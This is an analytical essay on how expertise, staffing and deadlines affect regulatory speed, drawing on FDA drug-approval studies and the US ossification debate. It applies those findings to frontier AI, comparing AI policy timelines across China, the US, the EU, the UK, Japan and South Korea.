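*Approval Times For New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew et al., 2003) analyzes 843 applications that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra FDA staff, and the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

The timing supports this conclusion. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reports that review staff had already been growing rapidly for about five years before the law took effect, because of larger federal budgets. Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors, said, "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people."

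The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter's technical notes to the study, reports several versions of the model, which make different assumptions about how approval times are distributed. Most adjust for the company, the disease and the year of submission. In five versions, 100 extra staff shortened the median approval time by 2.4 to 6.0 months, from a starting point of 22 to 26 months.

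The same five versions imply that a 1% increase in staff was associated with a 1.4% to 3.1% drop in the median time. If reviewers divided a fixed amount of work among more people, the median would fall by about 1%. A shrinking backlog could account for some of the larger drop, but the estimate may also partly reflect other improvements from the same years. Carpenter acknowledges that an observational study can't fully separate their effects from that of staffing. The staffing figure is a headcount for the FDA's drug centre, so it measures expertise only roughly.

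### A rush before the deadline

The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely a drug was to be approved in each month of its review if it was still awaiting a decision. The table gives some of their estimates for standard drugs, with 1 as the model's baseline.

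| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.70 | 3.80 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain except by the deadline. Priority drugs followed the same pattern, with a peak in month six. The deadline gave companies a date they could plan around. The delegation model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that an expert decides instantly.

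### Were the rushed drugs less safe?

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before the deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

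Carpenter conceded that the data contained mistakes, corrected them and added newer cases. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that in the revised data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved on deadline between 1993 and 2005 later left the market or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

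These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so moving a few from one group to the other could change the result considerably. The two sides also seem to have counted differently, since Carpenter's 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, far from a vast majority.

The 2012 paper reexamined the question with 337 drugs and more controls, including the disease, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline with all the others. The deadline group had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

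The withdrawal figure is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 12% for deadline drugs, with a range of 3% to 39%.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from reviewers skipping work at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of warnings and consults committees of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If this explanation is right, the deadlines deprived the FDA of some of the expertise that the fees were meant to buy.

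### The replies and later studies

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they cleaned the data and added those variables, the link between time pressure and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also been among the FDA officials who disputed the 2008 paper.

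A later paper by some of the same critics casts doubt on the mechanism. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that little of the easily quantified information in an FDA review predicted serious problems later, except priority status and a boxed warning at approval. They concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen the problems, in which case a few more weeks of review would not have helped.

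*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), published in JAMA, also found a deadline effect in an overlapping period. It covered 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

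So a fast review wasn't a bad sign in itself. Perhaps the FDA approves straightforward drugs early, and the difficult ones are still under review when the deadline approaches. Some of the extra safety problems would then come from the drugs themselves, and statistical controls can remove only part of that difference.

Comparisons of drugs from before and after the 1992 law are also inconclusive. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (again including Nardinelli), found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings. *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA’s drug approval* (Wolfe, 2014) described a newer study that found both warnings and safety withdrawals had become more common. None of these studies counts the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner, so the deadlines may have done more good than harm even if the safety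 effect is real.

Officials also rush when no formal deadline applies. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, analysed 3,312 drug approvals from the United States and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The researchers knew of no country that formally judged its regulators on year-end output. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia.

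Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and the EU, though the American estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Drugs that more people take generate more reports, but adjusting for the size of the American market did not change the result. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that companies were timing weak applications for a lax December review. The effect was larger in years when a larger share of approvals came in December, which suggests that workload matters as well as the date.

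### Staff and politics at the White House review office

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews most important American regulations for the president before they are published. People often see OIRA as purely political. If that is right, the length of a review should depend on whether the president likes the rule.

In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) study more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA reviewed. They argue that explaining executive policymaking requires political factors, organisational capacity and the interaction between them. The interaction matters most here. Suppose a president wants a rule on AI testing issued within a month, but OIRA has two people who can review it and forty other rules waiting. Political support can move the rule to the front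 of the queue, but those two people still have to review it, and the other forty rules wait longer.

Unlike the FDA in the drug studies, OIRA reviews other agencies' work, so its delays may reflect the quality of the drafts it receives, and even a well-staffed OIRA can't fully make up for poor ones. Using new measures of policymaking capacity, Bednar (2025, Stanford Law Review) found that capacity varies more across federal agencies than people often assume. An estimate from one agency, such as the FDA's 3.3 months per 100 staff, is therefore a poor guide to another.

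### Does procedure slow American rules?

Many legal scholars believe that public comment periods and the threat of lawsuits have "ossified" American rulemaking, meaning that rules take too long to make and use too much of an agency's resources.

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee have tested this claim more than once. Their 2010 paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. Agencies seemed able to issue many rules fairly quickly, and procedural constraints may even have sped them up. Any such speedup shrank, and possibly reversed, for proposals that had long been pending.

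Procedural requirements could speed up the public stage of some rulemakings and prolong it for others. An agency that knows it must answer objections may do more of the work before it publishes a proposal. That would shorten the public stage but lengthen the earlier work, which researchers can't see. A proposal that stalls anyway probably has determined opponents, and each extra requirement gives them another chance to delay it.

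*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the volume and speed of federal regulation from 1950 to 1990. According to the Washington Examiner's *Patience is still a virtue in the regulatory process*, the study compared how long the Interior Department took to finish rules before and after 1975, and found only fairly weak evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem.

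The law professor Richard Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), objecting to the dataset, the choice of periods and the standard for deciding how long is too long. He proposed relying on people who know how well agencies can carry out their missions, and wrote that a "veritable army" of them consider ossification a serious problem. Their experience is some evidence, but people remember rules that were delayed for years better than the many that went through without trouble.

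Earlier studies mostly support the Yackees' findings. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, cites a 1992 analysis of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long the rules took. It also cites a 2000 study of 71 cases, which found that agencies could usually still pursue their goals after judges sent their rules back.

However, timing data omit rules that officials never attempt because the process looks too hard, which helps Pierce's case. They also tend to count a minor adjustment the same as a bitterly contested rule. The Washington Examiner's point that agencies issued 81 major rules and 2,272 others in 2015 has the same weakness, since agencies could keep up that total while avoiding the most difficult subjects. There is therefore good evidence that agencies keep issuing ordinary rules, but much weaker evidence for rules that a powerful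 industry would fight, and frontier AI would probably need rules of that kind.

### What carries over to frontier AI

More staff would probably make AI evaluations faster too, but the FDA estimates can't be used to predict by how much. The FDA's drug centre had about 1,300 employees on average in Carpenter's sample, so 100 more was an increase of about 8%. The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began, so 100 more would nearly quadruple the unit. The 3.3-month reduction at the FDA is also longer than the whole of a 30-day review.

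By the time FDA reviewers receive an application, the company has usually spent five to ten years on human trials of a type that both the company and the agency accept as evidence. AI evaluators often have to invent the test, and specialists still disagree about basic matters such as how to count refusals. The first specialists an AI body hires might therefore lengthen its reviews by finding more that needs testing.

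A drug also stays the same after approval, so a finding about it stays useful for years. Developers keep changing their models, which makes the speed of a review matter more for AI than for drugs.

The research on deadlines is probably the most useful part of this evidence for designing a testing scheme, but missing a deadline would have a different consequence under the proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI than it does at the FDA. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so the danger is a hasty approval. The CAISI proposal would let a developer go ahead after a missed deadline, so the danger is that the model is released without a finding. A testing centre that depended on developers' fees and had to meet deadlines to keep them would have reason to finish every report on day 30, whether or not it was ready. The harm from rushing would be harder to notice than a late report,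 because a missed danger may take months to appear.

The FDA can refuse a drug, and approves only about 60% of applications. The studies therefore measure what happens when a body with legal power gains staff or deadlines. They can't be used to predict how more staff would affect a body without such power, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

The dispute over ossification matters less to American AI policy for now, because the government has mostly acted without rulemaking. It would matter more if Congress told an agency to write binding rules for frontier models. Even if the Yackees are right, a rule that took a year would still be several model releases behind when it took effect, unless it set general duties and left the tests to guidance that officials could change quickly.

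Researchers could study the drug deadlines because public records show when a company applied, when the FDA decided and what went wrong afterwards. AI has no comparable record, partly because officials in Washington and California keep much of the information secret. If governments released those three facts for each model they tested, researchers could begin to check whether rushed AI evaluations miss more problems than slower ones.

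## Whether expertise explains the differences between countries

The best-known explanation for why China and the United States govern differently is that engineers run China while lawyers run the United States. Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover History Lab, makes this argument in his 2025 book *Breakneck*. In *Empire of Engineers*, an excerpt from the book, Wang (2025) calls China "an engineering state, building big at breakneck speed" and the United States a "lawyerly society" that blocks "everything it can, good and bad".

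Wang's thesis is about reversals as well as speed. He argues that engineers treat social problems as mathematical exercises. They push hard in one direction and, if that fails, "switch with no loss of speed" to another. His examples include the one-child policy, the zero-Covid lockdowns, and a regulatory campaign that cut the value of Chinese technology companies by a trillion dollars within months. He wants China to learn to protect individuals and America to learn to build again.

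Applied to AI, the thesis suggests that Chinese policy should be fast and hard to foresee. American policy should be slow, and probably steadier.

### What the leaders studied

As evidence, Wang points out that by 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's highest body, had trained as engineers. The share of trained engineers in the wider Politburo has since fallen a long way and then partly recovered.

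| Politburo formed in | Technocrats (Li) | Engineers (Sine) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 75% | 70% |
| 2007 | 52% | – |
| 2012 | 16% | – |
| 2017 | 8% | 20% |
| 2022 | – | 33% |

The first column comes from *Chinese Technocrats 2.0* (Li, 2022), which counts only leaders who both trained and worked in engineering or natural science. The second is Jonathon Sine's count, cited in *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’* (Clark Aoqi Wu, 2025).

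China's internet regulator issued rules on deepfakes in 2019 and on recommendation algorithms in 2021, under the Politburo with the fewest technocrats in the table. A surge of engineers at the top therefore can't have started Chinese AI regulation. When engineers returned to the Politburo in 2022, they also specialised in fields other than AI. According to Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders*, five of the 13 new members had a background in military-industrial engineering.

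The American figures fit Wang's description better. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) counts 187 members with law degrees and 10 engineers. But lawyers are still a minority in both chambers, at 31.7% of the House and 47% of the Senate, and the fast federal decisions of 2026 came from the White House and the Commerce Department, not Congress.

Wu's main objection is that a country doesn't have to choose between engineers and lawyers, because any modern economy needs engineers to design projects and law to settle claims and enforce safety. He attributes China's building speed to local governments that can assemble land quickly and borrow through state-backed lenders, in a political system that limits lawsuits. He also suggests that countries elevate technocrats while they industrialise and demand more law once they are richer. Project Syndicate's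 *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025) calls the contrast between engineers and lawyers a false dichotomy and notes that Americans made the same complaint about their lawyers when Japan was booming forty years ago.

Wang anticipates some of this, writing that the United States can also move fast when it feels threatened and that the Communist Party is not staffed by far-sighted planners. He writes mostly about railways, factories and population control. AI rules are a hard case for his thesis because China, his "engineering state", requires approval before a chatbot launches, while the United States, his "lawyerly society", mostly doesn't.

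### Nine decisions side by side

The table counts days from the event that set off each decision.

| Decision | Trigger | First technical assessment | First official text | Binding on companies | Dates kept | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures | ChatGPT's release | Not public | 132 | 258 | Yes | No |
| EU: general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | No tests behind the threshold | 6 (already in progress) | 976; fines from 1,341 | Yes, but code 69 days late | No |
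| Japan: AI Promotion Act | ChatGPT's release | None identified | 910 (act passed) | 1,006, without fines | Yes | No |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | ChatGPT's release | None identified | 757 (act passed) | 1,149, with fines on hold | Act yes, decree late | No |
| California: SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047 | 170 (experts' draft) | About 280 (expanded bill) | 459 | Yes | No |
| US: testing order | Mythos announcement | None published by government | 56 | Never | Signing cancelled; framework on time | No |
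| US: export order | Fable 5's launch | None published by government | 3 | 3 | None set | 18 days after it was issued |
| UK: frontier AI bill | King's Speech, 2024 | Tests already under way | None by day 872 | Never | No | Ministers dropped it |
| EU: high-risk uses | Commission's 2021 proposal | Not about particular models | 0 | 2,416 at the earliest | No | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

Wang's thesis explains Chinese speed reasonably well and nearly everything else badly. The United States made both the fastest binding decision and the quickest reversal. China's measures have stayed in force since 2023, but China also changed course, dropping several of its draft's demands within three months and letting its promised AI law lapse. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes what the export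 order meant in practice. He had to write his June newsletter without Fable 5.

Five of the decisions can be timed from ChatGPT's release. The four democratic laws among them took effect between 976 and 1,149 days after it, within six months of each other, with California's at 1,128 days. Yet lawmakers used expertise in very different ways. California asked a group of professors, Japan relied on its ministries, South Korea relied on a ministry that knew telecoms best, and European legislators picked a compute threshold before they had a dedicated body to test models. If expertise set the pace, the dates should be further apart. However, four dates could fall close together by chance, and the EU already had a bill in progress before ChatGPT's release.

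### The response to Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a common test, because several governments had to respond to it at the same time.

Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings after six days. The US president signed an order after 56 days, without a published government test to support it. Japan issued a revised AI plan after 98 days, though the plan didn't name the model. The EU confirmed after 156 days that its cybersecurity agency had access to the successor, Mythos 5. Britain, which has the strongest public testing body, was the first to produce an assessment by a wide margin, but it was no closer to a binding rule than before.

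The comparison is imperfect because the governments didn't have equal access to the model. Anthropic gave the British government access first, probably partly because of its expertise. Expertise may therefore have helped the British both get the model and test it.

In September, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it withheld Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The case helps to separate skill from access, because the institute's staff were presumably as capable as they had been in August but couldn't assess a model they didn't have.

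### Rival explanations

The number of veto points fits the speed figures best. Excluding the European text that was already in progress, the three quickest official texts took 3, 56 and 132 days, and none needed a legislature's vote. Britain is the main exception. A government with a Commons majority faces few vetoes at home, yet ministers never published their bill. A law can pass quickly where there are few veto points, but only if there is the political will to pass it.

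Concentrated power also goes with speed, but its effect on predictability varies. A handful of officials imposed the American export order and then withdrew it, and a few telephone calls preceded the cancelled signing in May. China's measures came from an even more centralised system, and they lasted. One difference is that the Chinese regulator published a draft and took comments for a month, while the Commerce Department did neither. Centralised power also does not guarantee that someone is clearly responsible for every problem. The Asia Society describes China's AI governance as fragmented by design, with Xi Jinping balancing senior leaders' portfolios instead of giving one of them the whole subject. This may partly explain why China still has no lead agency for frontier risk.

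Having AI companies at home matters most when a government wants to stop something. The US government could shut off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening. Britain, Japan and South Korea could not do the same to Mythos, and British ministers said openly that they might lose access if they passed a law. But the EU, with few frontier developers of its own, passed the strictest penalties of any government in the table. A government with AI companies at home also has a reason to protect them. France and Germany resisted binding duties on models while they had start-ups hoping to build them, and South Korea set its compute threshold above the amount any Korean company had used to train a model.

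All of these governments feared losing a race, so this fear explains the differences between them poorly. It helps explain why some rules are weak, such as the voluntary American testing scheme and the Japanese act without fines. It can't explain the export order, which hurt a leading American developer and the government's own campaign to sell American AI abroad.

Changes of government predict how long a policy lasts better than how quickly it arrives. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a rule on exports of advanced chips was dropped before it took effect. An official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, which began in Geneva in May 2024, also did not continue after the transition. But the fastest reversal in the table happened under a single president, and the same party made and broke the British promise.

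Nine decisions are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially because they overlap. China has few veto points, concentrated power and domestic companies, and it had no change of leader. Any of these four factors could explain its 258 days.

Comparing decisions within one government holds more factors constant than comparing countries does. The same administration issued the two American orders ten days apart, and both concerned much the same technology. One invited companies to volunteer, while the other bound Anthropic within hours. The difference came from the legal power officials chose to use. Similarly, experts wrote both the EU's code of practice and its first technical standard, but the code took far less time. The rules for reaching agreement probably mattered more than how much the experts knew.

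### Are democracies too slow?

*The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, describes a fear that authoritarian governments will always outpace democracies on AI. It starts from a January 2026 Pentagon directive requiring the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow imagines China deciding on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and having it running nationwide by Friday.

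The example concerns how fast a government uses AI, not how fast it regulates AI. In the regulatory cases, the supposed gap depends on which legal instruments one compares. China's agency regulation took 258 days, while the closest American equivalent, an agency order under an existing statute, took three. It is fairer to compare the European and Korean laws with a comprehensive Chinese statute, and there China is behind, since it announced an AI law in June 2023 and still doesn't have one.

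Democracies can evidently act within days if a statute already gives officials the power, but such powers often come without the notice and explanation that make a decision foreseeable. Enow proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. The export order was quick but lacked most of the other features of this arrangement.

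Enow also argues that open scrutiny catches mistakes, citing Chinese Covid apps whose false alarms confined people to their homes. The AI cases give this some support. China removed an impossible accuracy requirement from its draft after public comment, so the benefit isn't limited to democracies.

### Scoring governments

A larger sample would help, and two 2026 projects offer ways to compare governments systematically.

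The World Internet Conference based its survey of 24 countries on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers combined these into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each, from S (the best) to D. They deliberately published no overall scores or rankings. Technical evaluation was among the weaker areas, though nearly half the countries had relatively stable arrangements for safety research. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

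Prabhakar and colleagues propose scoring a country's whole set of AI policies from 1 to 5 on each of 25 criteria. Some of their questions would be very useful here, such as whether outside testers have enough access and whether a bad result leads to a fix. So far they have published only an illustration of scoring for legal force, which gives the EU and South Korean laws a 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance a 2. They have no results on technical evaluation.

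Prabhakar and colleagues give five categories equal weight by default, which can hide a weakness in the category most relevant to a study. A country with a 1 on safety and a 5 on everything else would average 4.2, the same as a country with 4.2 throughout. If a study of frontier models gave safety 60% of the weight and the other categories 10% each, the first country would fall to 2.6 and the second would stay at 4.2. For this reason, they advise readers to start with the category scores, and they warn that the total is "not a causal estimate".

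Neither project can show that expertise makes policy faster or steadier. The World Internet Conference gives credit for binding rules on general-purpose models, so a country that legislates quickly looks better prepared because it has legislated. Richer countries also tend to have more specialists and more developed institutions of every kind, which makes the effect of expertise hard to separate from that of wealth. The 24 countries aren't fully independent cases, because France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU regulations. Both methods rely on documents, so a well-drafted law that nobody enforces could score well. Following the same governments for years, as researchers have done with drug regulators, would be more informative.

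### Companies as co-regulators

Comparisons of government expertise may also overlook where most of it is. In *Techno-Federalism*, Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues that the American and Chinese systems are both fragmented and are partly converging. American states lead on AI regulation. China's central government has more control, but local governments carry out AI policy and experiment with it. Wu attributes the convergence to industry, which he sees as a third regulator in both countries, alongside central and local government. Companies supply the technology and can exploit differences between jurisdictions to get the rules they prefer.

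Much of the evidence fits. California lets developers write the safety frameworks that the state then enforces, the White House accord leaves minimum standards to the companies, and Chinese companies help write the standards for testing chatbots. But the resemblance between the two countries has limits. California could bind the country's largest developers without federal approval, whereas Chinese leaders decide which local experiments spread. The federal government has also been much more involved since Mythos than Wu's account of a back-seat role would suggest.

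If companies are co-regulators, regulatory capture is a danger. It is hard to identify from outside because a regulator may soften a rule either after learning something from a company or after giving in to it. One rough test is whether companies were unable to meet the abandoned duty or merely didn't want to. By that test, China's weakening of its accuracy requirement looks like learning, while California's removal of yearly audits looks more like giving in.

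In-house experts can protect a government from capture by checking what companies tell it, but they often come from those same companies. When the White House reportedly removed the head of its testing centre over his past at Anthropic, it avoided one conflict of interest but lost some expertise.

### When experts disagree

Handing a decision to experts also assumes that they broadly agree, and they often don't agree about frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's contributors, who include Chinese companies and European academics, describe fraud, cyberattacks and false information as harms that are already happening. They consider the likelihood and triggers of catastrophic risks uncertain, but they still recommend tests before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Another group could accept the same evidence and put its resources into preventing fraud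 instead.

Some disagreements are about facts, and testing can settle them. Before December 2026, specialists could reasonably argue about whether a model could get through the British institute's hardest practice network. Twelve successes in twelve attempts left much less room for argument, at least for an undefended network.

The Fable 5 dispute was harder to resolve this way. Anthropic and the government both had specialists, who may have agreed on what the model could do but disagreed on how much risk to accept. A government that defers to experts has to choose which ones, and that choice is political. China's internet regulator makes a similar choice whenever it assigns a new rule to its lawyers or its cybersecurity staff.
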